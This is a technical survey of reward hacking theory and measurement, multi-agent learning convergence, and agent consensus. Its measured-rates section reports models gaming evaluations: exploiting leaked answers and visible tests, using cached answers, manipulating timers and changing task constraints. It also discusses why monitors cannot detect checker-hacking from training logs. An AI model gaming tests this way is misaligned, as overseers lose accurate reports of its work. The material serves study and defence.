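Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies identically. The argument is short when a policy may choose at random between two plans at the start. Two unhackable, non-trivial rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy. If we play the best with probability δ and the worst otherwise, both J₁ and J₂ rise steadily with δ. Any other policy π matches this mixture at some δ = α under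 J₁ and at some δ = β under J₂. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. Hence α = β for every π, and the two rankings are the same.

The values of policies in a finite set are separated by gaps, so a proxy can rank policies with slightly different values equally without reversing any large difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such a set, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Excluding policies with low proxy reward does not make such a proxy possible, because most of the remaining policies can still be changed slightly in any way without leaving the set.

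Trained networks fit neither case neatly. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it can't represent every small change to its policy. For infinite policy sets restricted in this way, Skalse and colleagues give examples both with and without unhackable pairs. The definition is also strict, since one badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training never reaches them. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for almost any proxy, but leaves open how much harm a given amount of optimisation does.

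### The over-optimisation curve

In the length example, the true gain was m − m²/4 and the KL divergence was m²/2. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then m = √2·d and the gain is √2·d − d²/2. This has the general form

R(d) = d(a − bd).

Setting the derivative a − 2bd to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

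Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this curve in experiments. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, at a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. They chose the formula for the curve using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

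For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(a − b·ln d), which falls more slowly and reaches zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a limit tuned for one method doesn't carry over to the other. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence, so it was equivalent to stopping early.

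Independent normal noise in the proxy would not produce such a peak. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy, however far the proxy is optimized. The true reward can fall only if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed or, as in the length example, depend on what the model is doing.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and the reinforcement-learning curve fits them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

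How far one can safely go depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit matches the length example, where a KL divergence of m²/2 gave an increase of m standard deviations. The second holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws averages at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, raising the KL divergence above 8.7 cannot improve the bound and only allows more exploitation of the proxy's errors.

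An experiment tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the amount of data, so 500 times more data raises it by only 40 per cent. The fit explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when labels are exact and about 95 to 96 per cent when they are noisy. For the smallest proxy, a plain ln M fits about equally well. Because the gold model is itself a model, the experiment measures how well one model reproduces another's preferences.

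### When a KL penalty fails

The bound above depends on normally distributed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

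Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a billion. A policy that produces them in one answer in a hundred, and otherwise answers as before, raises the average error by 15. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.15, which could raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most 0.55 standard deviations. If the policy instead produces errors above a million in one answer in 100,000, the gain is still 15 but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. In both cases at least 99 per cent of the answers are unchanged, so the true quality barely changes.

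By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true reward arbitrarily high if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence matters as much as light tails. In the length example, the error, x²/4, is light-tailed, but relaxing the penalty still ruins the answers because the error grows with the same feature that the proxy rewards.

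The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, and they think the errors of real reward models are probably not independent. The heavy-tail theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Bounding the reward prevents this particular failure but not hacking in general, since the digit checker was hacked even though it gave only 0 or 1. A KL penalty has a limited effect there too. The exact optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty weight, and then rescales. Correct answers and hacks both receive a reward of 1, so at best the penalty keeps the ratio between them the same as in the starting model.

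### What the replacements guarantee

Several proposals replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of (new probability/old probability) − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. It increases much more than KL when behaviour that used to be rare becomes more likely. For the policy that turned a one-in-a-billion answer into a one-in-a-hundred answer, χ² is about 100,000.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to bound the true reward from below. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and split the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with it. No policy can raise the remainder by more than √χ², so

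true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

With χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. A correlation of 0.5 does not guarantee a true gain, because the bound is negative.

The divergence must compare how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. Comparing only the actions misses small differences that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin each time than the base policy, but its patients ended up far outside the healthy range. The table shows true reward, where higher is better.

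| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For the language model, the two ways of comparing policies are the same, and the advantage of χ² over KL is within the spread between runs. The table also reports each method at the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which a developer would not normally have access to. The theorem has the same problem, because nobody can know r without some measurements of the true reward.

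In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make a one-line change to a standard method for training on preference pairs. They prove that the number of comparisons the changed method needs to do nearly as well as some target policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on how well they cover every policy the model might reach. The proof assumes that raters' choices follow a fixed logistic function of the difference in reward. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for preferences in general.

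Another approach lowers the reward wherever the reward model is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the adjusted reward −β · ln E[e^(−r/β)], where E averages over the rewards the model considers possible. If these are 0 and 2 with equal probability and β = 1, the adjusted reward is 0.57 instead of 1. It approaches the plain average as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β shrinks. This helps only if the reward model is unsure in the cases it gets wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a related method beats ordinary best-of-n, but in a setting it describes as a simplified abstraction. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where the reward model is accurate. When Moya and colleagues tried gradient regularisation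 in a small simulated problem, hacks still increased.

### Is hacking an equilibrium?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no patch can remove reward hacking, because any evaluation measures fewer aspects of quality than matter. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that their bonus ignores. An agent divides a budget of effort among N aspects of quality, of which the evaluation measures k. Effort e on aspect i produces quality g(e), with diminishing returns, and the agent maximises the sum of vᵢg(eᵢ), where

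vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation measures aspect i, and vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if not.

The developer's own weight is wᵢ, the evaluation's weight is rᵢ, and λ is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent.

Their first proposition is that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured aspect than the developer would want, usually puts in less, and delivers less total value. For example, suppose two aspects are equally important but only one is measured, with all wᵢ and rᵢ equal to 1, λ = 0.5 and g(e) = 2√e. The best split of effort is 50:50, but the agent puts 80 per cent into the measured aspect and loses 5 per cent of the value.

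The result follows from the model, but the model assumes more than that measurement is limited. A single score that happened to equal the developer's goal would measure one dimension out of N and cause no distortion. The distortion comes from the formula for vᵢ, in which some aspects have no effect on the evaluation. Wang and Huang also offer an index, vᵢ/wᵢ, for predicting hacks before deployment, and claim that a measured aspect with an index below 1 receives too little effort. With r₁ lowered to 0.9 in the example, the measured aspect's index is 0.95, yet it receives 78 per cent of the effort.

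The second proposition concerns agents with T tools. Because tools interact in pairs, the number of aspects grows at least in proportion to T². Wang and Huang prove that if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than this, the measured share of aspects tends to zero. They then conclude that distortion keeps getting worse, reasoning that it always rises as coverage falls, but the first proposition does not establish this. In the example above, extended to many aspects, the loss peaks at 5.7 per cent when a third of the aspects are measured. At 1 per cent coverage it is only 0.5 per cent, because almost all aspects are neglected equally. If the same total reward is instead concentrated on the few measured aspects, the loss at 1 per cent coverage is 80 per cent. The conclusion therefore needs an assumption about how reward is distributed.

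Two further claims are explicitly conjectures: that beyond some level of capability an agent starts to degrade the evaluation itself, and that there is a range in which more capable agents serve the developer worse. The paper contains no experiments. Its agent solves the allocation problem exactly, whereas a trained model has whatever habits training produced. The paper's theoretical model is a reasonable guide to where to look for neglect, but weak evidence that neglect must grow.

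### Measured rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests how often tool-using models exploit flaws in their tasks, such as leaked answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 86 and 89 per cent of the tasks, with an exploit rate of 0 per cent. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rates between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9 per cent. Both it and OpenAI's o1 tried to change the constraints of their tasks. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

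*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model that did not have R1-Zero's reinforcement learning and had an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent. The comparison suggests that this training encouraged exploits, but it covers one family of models and one set of tasks. The survey also describes cases from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in which models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited test cases in one of METR's preliminary evaluations.

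Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that hacking worsens as models become more capable, because stronger optimisation finds more ways to exploit what the proxy fails to measure. In the benchmark, the models with the highest success rates had no recorded exploits. This does not fit the proposed pattern, but it does not refute the idea, because developers may have trained these models specifically against such exploits.

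An exploit rate means little without its test conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends stating what counts as one case, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, who decides what is an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. The number of runs matters especially when the observed rate is zero, because the true rate could still be 1 per cent after 300 runs without an exploit.

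### Checks to run

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell from the training log alone whether a model is hacking its checker. They compare two cases, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same log. A monitor that reads the answers can do better only because it has its own knowledge of what is correct.

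The remedy is to audit accepted answers. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of hacks to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Moya and colleagues also feed audits back into training. Their correction makes the audited hacks less likely, after removing any part of the update that would change how fast acceptance grows, so the probability the hacks lose goes to correct answers. They prove a bound on the share of hacks that has the same form as input-to-state stability, with one term that decays and one that depends on the continuing pressure towards hacking. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer and that the audits cover every hack the model can produce. In the digit task, the correction raised correctness from 2.2 to 97.2 per cent, and to 95.2 per cent with audits of only a quarter of accepted answers.

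Before training against a learned reward model, one can test whether it prefers genuine answers to hacked ones. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of such answers, and they preferred the genuine answer in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs on average. But one model chose correctly in only 21 per cent of pairs in which the hack removed expressions of uncertainty.

During training, the developer needs a measure of the goal that plays no part in the reward, such as hidden tests or fresh human ratings. Using it to choose the best of 20 checkpoints is a form of best-of-20 selection, so the final figure should come from a second measure. A larger reward model is not a safe substitute for either measure. Laidlaw and colleagues used one as the true reward but did not train a language model on it, because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

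Held-out scores from early checkpoints can help predict the peak. If the gain follows d(a − bd), dividing it by d gives a straight line, a − bd. In the length example, the gain is 0.58 at d = 0.5 and 0.91 at d = 1. The ratios are 1.16 and 0.91, so b = 0.5 and a = 1.41, which correctly puts the peak at d = a/(2b) = 1.41. For reinforcement learning, one plots the same ratio against ln d. Real scores are noisy, so this takes more than two checkpoints.

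One can also detect a separation between proxy and goal from a single checkpoint. Along the path of policies that gain the most proxy reward for each amount of KL divergence, the true reward rises exactly as long as it correlates positively with the proxy among the current model's answers. In the length example, that correlation is 0.94 at the start, 0.82 at m = 1 and zero at the peak, m = 2. Actual training only approximates this path, so a falling correlation is only a warning. To check for this, one samples several answers to each prompt, scores them on both measures and averages the covariances within prompts. Pooling the prompts can hide the change, because easy prompts get high scores on both measures whatever the model does.

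## When several learners converge, cycle or diverge

Gradient descent can converge because it keeps lowering one fixed loss. When several programs learn at once, as pricing agents in the same market do, each is part of the others' environment, so an update by one changes the others' loss. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a learner faces an ordinary single-learner problem only while the others are not updating, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not cover agents that train together.

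### A game where gradient steps spiral outwards

Suppose one player picks a number x to make the product xy small, and another picks y to make it large. At x = y = 0 neither can gain by changing its number alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx,

and their squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

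With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, so the distance grows by 64 per cent in 100 steps. The single-learner rule, which limits the step size to 2 divided by the curvature, does not prevent this. For a fixed y, the loss xy is linear in x, so its curvature is zero and the rule allows any step size.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, leave the players circling forever at 1.92 times their starting distance. With infinitesimal steps they circle at a constant distance and keep returning to where they began. No Lyapunov function can decrease throughout that motion, because its value must be the same each time the players return to the same point. The players have no common quantity to lower, because one minimizes xy and the other minimizes −xy.

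The extragradient method fixes this with a trial step. Both players compute where a plain step would take them, evaluate their gradients there, and apply those gradients from the original point:

x ← x − η(y + ηx), y ← y + η(x − ηy).

The new terms, −η²x and −η²y, pull both numbers towards zero. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, or 0.9901, and after 100 steps 61 per cent of the distance remains. Optimistic methods avoid the trial step by extrapolating from the previous round, using 2y_t − y_{t−1} in place of y_t and likewise for x. In this game they also leave 61 per cent after 100 steps, with half as many gradient calculations.

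The extragradient step ensures convergence only if both players use it. If the first player uses it and the second uses the plain gradient step, the pair moves around an ellipse forever. This kind of convergence guarantee depends on the method every learner uses, so a developer who controls only one of them cannot rely on it.

### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

In a general game, each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, and the strategies in a Nash equilibrium may be random but are independent of one another. A player's regret after T rounds is

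R = max_a Σ [payoff of always playing a − payoff received],

where the sum runs over the rounds and keeps the others' actions as they were. With a no-regret algorithm, R/T goes to zero.

In a two-player zero-sum game, adding the two regrets cancels the payoffs that the players actually received. If u is the first player's payoff and x̄ and ȳ are the average strategies, what remains is

(R₁ + R₂)/T = max_a u(a, ȳ) − min_b u(x̄, b).

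The right-hand side is the duality gap, the total the players could gain if each responded perfectly to the other's average strategy. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, so the average strategies approach equilibrium as the regrets go to zero.

In other games the players' payoffs don't cancel, and no-regret play guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action. If every player's average regret is at most ε, the distribution of past play satisfies this definition to within ε.

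The definition allows obvious waste. Suppose two agents each choose channel 1 or channel 2 and earn 1 if they match, and each can also pay a fee of 0.1 that buys nothing. They alternate between matching on channel 1 and matching on channel 2, and both always pay the fee. Each earns 0.9 per round, while the best fixed action would have matched only half the time and earned 0.5. Neither agent has any regret, although each would earn 0.1 more in every round by not paying. Their average strategies, which are to choose a channel at random and pay the fee, aren't a Nash equilibrium, because each agent could gain 0.1 by dropping the fee.

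A correlated equilibrium rules out this waste by also requiring that no player can gain by replacing one action with another wherever it occurs. Some learning rules reach correlated equilibria, but Garrido-Merchán warns that people often wrongly attribute this stronger result to ordinary no-regret play.

### Potential games

Some games do have a quantity that all players lower together. In a potential game, a single function Φ changes by exactly as much as a player's cost whenever that player alone changes its action. Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on each road in minutes equals the number of cars on it. With n cars on one road and m on the other, the potential is

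Φ = (1 + 2 + … + n) + (1 + 2 + … + m).

If 7 drivers take one road and 3 take the other, a driver who leaves the busier road cuts their delay from 7 minutes to 4, and Φ falls from 34 to 31. Φ can take only finitely many values, so if drivers switch one at a time and only when they gain, the switching must eventually stop. It can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

Players can cycle when they all move at once. If ten drivers have two roads to choose from, all start on one, and each responds to yesterday's traffic, they all switch to the empty road, and the next day they all switch back. Convergence proofs for potential games therefore need players to take small steps, move in turn, or have inertia, which means they sometimes keep their old action even when another looks better.

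### Rates in zero-sum games

For two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, the known convergence rates depend on what the players observe and on what has to converge. The table shows how fast the duality gap shrinks over T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Players observe | What converges | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff of every action | Averages | Standard no-regret | T^(−1/2) |
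| The payoff of every action | Averages | Optimistic | T^(−1) |
| The payoff of every action | Strategies played | Extragradient, optimistic gradient | T^(−1/2) |
| The payoff of every action | Strategies played | Optimistic multiplicative weights | c^T, with c < 1 depending on the game |
| Only their own payoff | Averages | Standard no-regret | T^(−1/2) |
| Only their own payoff | Strategies played | Best possible, average gap | T^(−1/3) |
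| Only their own payoff | Strategies played | Best possible, root-mean-square gap | T^(−1/4) |

Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, call T^(−1/2) the best last-iterate rate that applies to all such games when players see every payoff. A conversion by Cai and colleagues does better. Both players play the running averages of an underlying algorithm's strategies, so that after t rounds the first player sees the payoffs Aȳ_t, where A is the payoff matrix. It then computes

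t·Aȳ_t − (t − 1)·Aȳ_{t−1} = Ay_t,

which is what the underlying algorithm needs as its next input. The strategies played are now the averages themselves, so an optimistic algorithm's rate of T^(−1) carries over to them.

The constant c in the geometric rate c^T can be so close to 1 that the bound is of no practical use, even though the rate looks much faster. Nobody knows whether a geometric rate is possible with a constant that depends only on the number of actions. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove a geometric rate for their method, but they also prove that the method is not a no-regret algorithm, so it may do badly against an opponent that uses a different method.

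When players see only their own payoffs, requiring last-iterate convergence slows learning. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Harder Path* with a game in which the second player's equilibrium strategy is a fair coin flip, which makes both of the first player's actions equally good. The first player's own best strategy still depends on the sign of a small payoff difference ε, which it has to learn. When the second player departs from the fair coin by δ, each round provides information proportional to δ²ε², so learning the sign takes about 1/(δ²ε²) rounds.

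If δ can stay large, differences down to T^(−1/2) are detectable. But if the second player's strategy must itself converge, δ must shrink to about ε, which gives Tε⁴ = 1 and a limit of T^(−1/4). If only the average gap must be small, the second player can make large departures in a fraction ε of the rounds, which gives Tε³ = 1 and a limit of T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for averages, a million for the average gap and 100 million for the root-mean-square gap.

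Fiegel and colleagues also give algorithms that match these limits. One alternates between rounds of ordinary no-regret learning and rounds in which both players use the resulting averages. The players share a random number at the start to know which rounds are which. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, reach T^(−1/4) with high probability when players choose from a continuous range, such as prices. Their players observe the exact payoff of the chosen strategy, not that of a randomly sampled action, so the two results are not directly comparable.

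Developers could avoid the slower rates by averaging policies, but it is unclear how to do this when neural networks represent the policies, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour.

Noise can also leave a permanent error. In *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, Zhang and Stella (2026) study a rule that moves probability towards actions with a positive advantage, meaning a payoff above the player's current average. With exact payoffs in a zero-sum game, this rule has a Lyapunov function, half the sum of the squared positive advantages. With noisy payoffs, they prove only that play ends up within a distance of equilibrium that grows with the noise. Smaller steps do not help, because the rule replaces negative advantages with zero. If an action's true advantage is zero but the player observes +1 or −1 equally often, the rule acts on an average advantage of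 0.5.

### Cycles and chaos behind good averages

Outside these classes, play may never settle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, survey cases in which strong guarantees for averages hold while play diverges, repeats periodically or is chaotic. In chaotic play, tiny initial differences lead to completely different later behaviour. Numerical studies they cite suggest that chaos is typical in general games, and it can occur with only two players. A plot of average regret would show steady improvement in all these cases.

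### Learners that don't know each other's payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's updates may depend on its own payoffs and on what the others play, but not on the others' payoffs. Agents from competing companies normally learn under this restriction. (Fiegel and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which players do not see the others' actions either.) *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules that depend smoothly on the current strategies alone. It also requires every eigenvalue of the rule's linear approximation at the equilibrium to have a negative real part, which makes nearby trajectories approach the equilibrium exponentially.

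The proof uses three players in a ring. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, restate it in convenient variables. Player i has two actions and chooses a bias s_i between −1 (always the second action) and 1 (always the first). The relevant part of its payoff is

s_i(t_i − s_{i+1}),

where t_i is a small number in player i's own payoff and player 3's successor is player 1. A player is willing to randomise only if its successor's bias equals t_i. The only equilibrium is therefore s₂ = t₁, s₃ = t₂ and s₁ = t₃, so each player has to play a number that appears only in its predecessor's payoff.

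When all three t's are zero, the equilibrium is at zero. Player 2 cannot tell this game from one with t₁ = 0.01, where the equilibrium has player 2 at 0.01 and the others at zero. Its rule must therefore keep it still at 0.01, and at every other small value, whenever the others are at zero. The same holds for each player, so none of them corrects its own drift, and every diagonal entry in the matrix of the rule's partial derivatives at the equilibrium is zero. Convergence in the theorem's sense requires all the eigenvalues of this matrix to have negative real parts, which is impossible because they add up to zero.

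The argument uses only games arbitrarily close to this one, so excluding a few odd games does not avoid it. It does not apply to zero-sum and potential games, because in those games a player's own payoffs reveal something about the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that memory and randomness also help. Players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in fixed actions with probability 1, if one exists.

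Such a search can take too long. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in games with n players and two actions each, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in n to guarantee even an approximate Nash equilibrium, for some fixed level of accuracy.

### Obstacles that remain with full information

Some obstacles to convergence remain even when players share all their payoffs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-player game, with three actions per player, in which no continuous, deterministic rule that stays still at every Nash equilibrium is convergent, whatever the players know. A rule is convergent in this sense if some continuous function V always decreases as the rule runs outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

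In this game, the equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. We can stretch an imaginary rubber sheet across the loop and let the rule move every point of it. The sheet's edge stays fixed because the rule does not move equilibria. If the rule converged, it would eventually carry the whole sheet into a thin tube around the loop. A continuous rule cannot do this, because the sheet would have to tear to fit inside the tube while still spanning the loop.

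Games with a loop of exact equilibria are exceptional, because almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop. For approximate equilibria, the obstacle remains after such changes. The 2022 paper finds it for tolerances up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. However, the target in that case is demanding, because the rule's long-run behaviour must fill the entire set of approximate equilibria.

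In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) find similar loops in games with continuous choices, which are closer to training neural networks. They study first-order equilibria, where, to a first approximation, no player can improve its payoff by a small change. They construct a zero-sum game with a quadratic payoff, where each player sets three numbers between 0 and 1. Its first-order equilibria are a six-edged loop and one separate point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule that stays still at all these equilibria can both make the whole set stable and converge to it from every starting point. This result covers extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, with the usual kinds of finite memory. The positive results for zero-sum games don't conflict with it, because they assume payoffs without the curvature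 that creates the loop.

### Why not jump straight to an equilibrium?

Players would converge if they picked one equilibrium and moved towards it, a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell mention. But this rule is not uncoupled, because computing the equilibrium requires knowing every player's payoffs.

The rule also avoids much of the 2023 theorem's restriction. In a game with isolated equilibria, Milionis and colleagues let players move towards a chosen equilibrium y at a speed that drops to zero at every equilibrium, and use the squared distance to y as V. In the looped game, the players can still reach an equilibrium from every starting point. The rule fails the definition only because some paths begin next to one point of the loop and end at another, so V cannot be constant on the loop. The theorem therefore rules out stable attraction to the whole set of equilibria, but not convergence to some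 equilibrium. Soleymani and colleagues likewise exempt methods that converge to one selected point, as well as random and discontinuous methods.

The remaining difficulty is finding y. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that one step of the rule is as hard to compute as the equilibrium. The step gives a direction, the equilibrium lies on the line in that direction, and they have an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a given line. An efficient way to compute the step would therefore imply that every problem reducible to finding a Nash equilibrium has an efficient algorithm (P = PPAD), which most researchers doubt.

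Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for every rule that converges in all games and whose individual steps are easy to compute. They prove the weaker result that such a rule, if it also had an easily computed Lyapunov function, would imply PPAD = CLS, another equality that most researchers think is false. The general conjecture is open because easy steps may still add up to an exponentially long path. These obstacles don't matter for a small game with known payoffs, because a developer can compute an equilibrium in advance and install it.

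### What a multi-agent convergence claim has to state

Besides the sequence and the rate, a claim about several learners has to specify the games it covers, the set the learners approach, what each learner observes, how noisy those observations are, and which algorithm each learner runs. For the xy game, a complete claim would be that if both players use extragradient steps of 0.1 with exact gradients, their distance from the only equilibrium shrinks by 0.5 per cent per step from any starting point.

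If there are several equilibria, a claim of convergence should specify which one the agents reach. Two robots that always pass each other on the left are at an equilibrium, and so are two that always pass on the right. But a robot from the first pair will collide with one from the second, even though both training runs converged. Agents that communicate can use an agreement protocol to choose the same equilibrium.

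### Equilibria that are bad for everyone

Suppose two agents share a server, and each can wait its turn or keep resending its requests. If both wait, each earns 3, and if both resend, each earns 1. If only one resends, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Resending earns an agent 1 more than waiting, whatever the other does, so both agents learn to resend.

This game has nearly every favourable property in this section. It has one Nash equilibrium, which is also its only coarse correlated equilibrium, and simple uncoupled rules converge to it in the last iterate. It is also a potential game, but the potential that both agents increase is the number of agents resending. Each ends with a payoff of 1 when both could have had 3. A convergence report should therefore compare the agents' payoffs at the limit with what they could achieve by acting jointly.

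*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) gives a more hopeful result for equilibria in which players randomise. If such an equilibrium has a property the paper calls local uniform stability, which lets a standard family of uncoupled rules learn it, then no small joint change would benefit every player. But this holds only after removing from each player's payoff the part that their own choice cannot affect, which can include harm from other players.

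For example, in matching pennies two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If showing heads also makes the opponent lose 3, the equilibrium is still for both to flip fair coins, because neither player can affect its own extra loss. Each then loses 1.5 per round on average. If both always showed tails, one would win 1 and the other would lose 1, so both would be better off.

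## Reaching agreement among language-model agents

The two robots that pass on different sides would not collide if they agreed on a side before moving. Teams of language-model agents face the same problem when they must settle on one plan, diagnosis or answer. Long before language models existed, control theorists and computer scientists proved when simple programs can agree. Their proofs cover programs that, unlike language models, follow a fixed rule.

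### Averaging on a network

Suppose each agent holds a number and keeps moving it towards the numbers of its neighbours in a network:

dxᵢ/dt = Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where the sum runs over agent i's neighbours. For the whole group this is dx/dt = −Lx, where L is a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal entries count each agent's neighbours, and its other entries are −1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 for every other pair. If all links run both ways, the group's average never changes. Let V be the sum of the squared distances from that average. Then

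dV/dt ≤ −2λ₂V,

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. (The smallest is always zero and belongs to the state in which everyone agrees.) So V works as a Lyapunov function for disagreement, and the distance from agreement shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₂t).

For three agents in a line, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, so λ₂ = 1. If all three are neighbours, the eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3, so λ₂ = 3. If the agents start at 0, 5 and 10, the gap between the largest and smallest values falls from 10 to 3.7 after one unit of time in the line, but to 0.5 when all three are neighbours. If the network splits into two pieces, λ₂ is zero and the pieces can settle on different numbers.

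Averaging does not protect a network against an agent that breaks the rule. If one agent in a connected network ignores its neighbours and keeps repeating 100, all the others converge to 100.

### Agents that lie

A Byzantine agent may send arbitrary messages, including different messages to different members. In a group of three, one such agent is enough to make guaranteed agreement impossible. Suppose a leader sends an order to two followers, who then tell each other what they received. The first follower receives "left" from the leader, but the second reports receiving "right". The first cannot tell which of the other two is lying, and it has to go left in case the leader is honest. If the leader is the liar and sent "right" to the second follower, the second has to go right for the same reason, and the two honest followers disagree.

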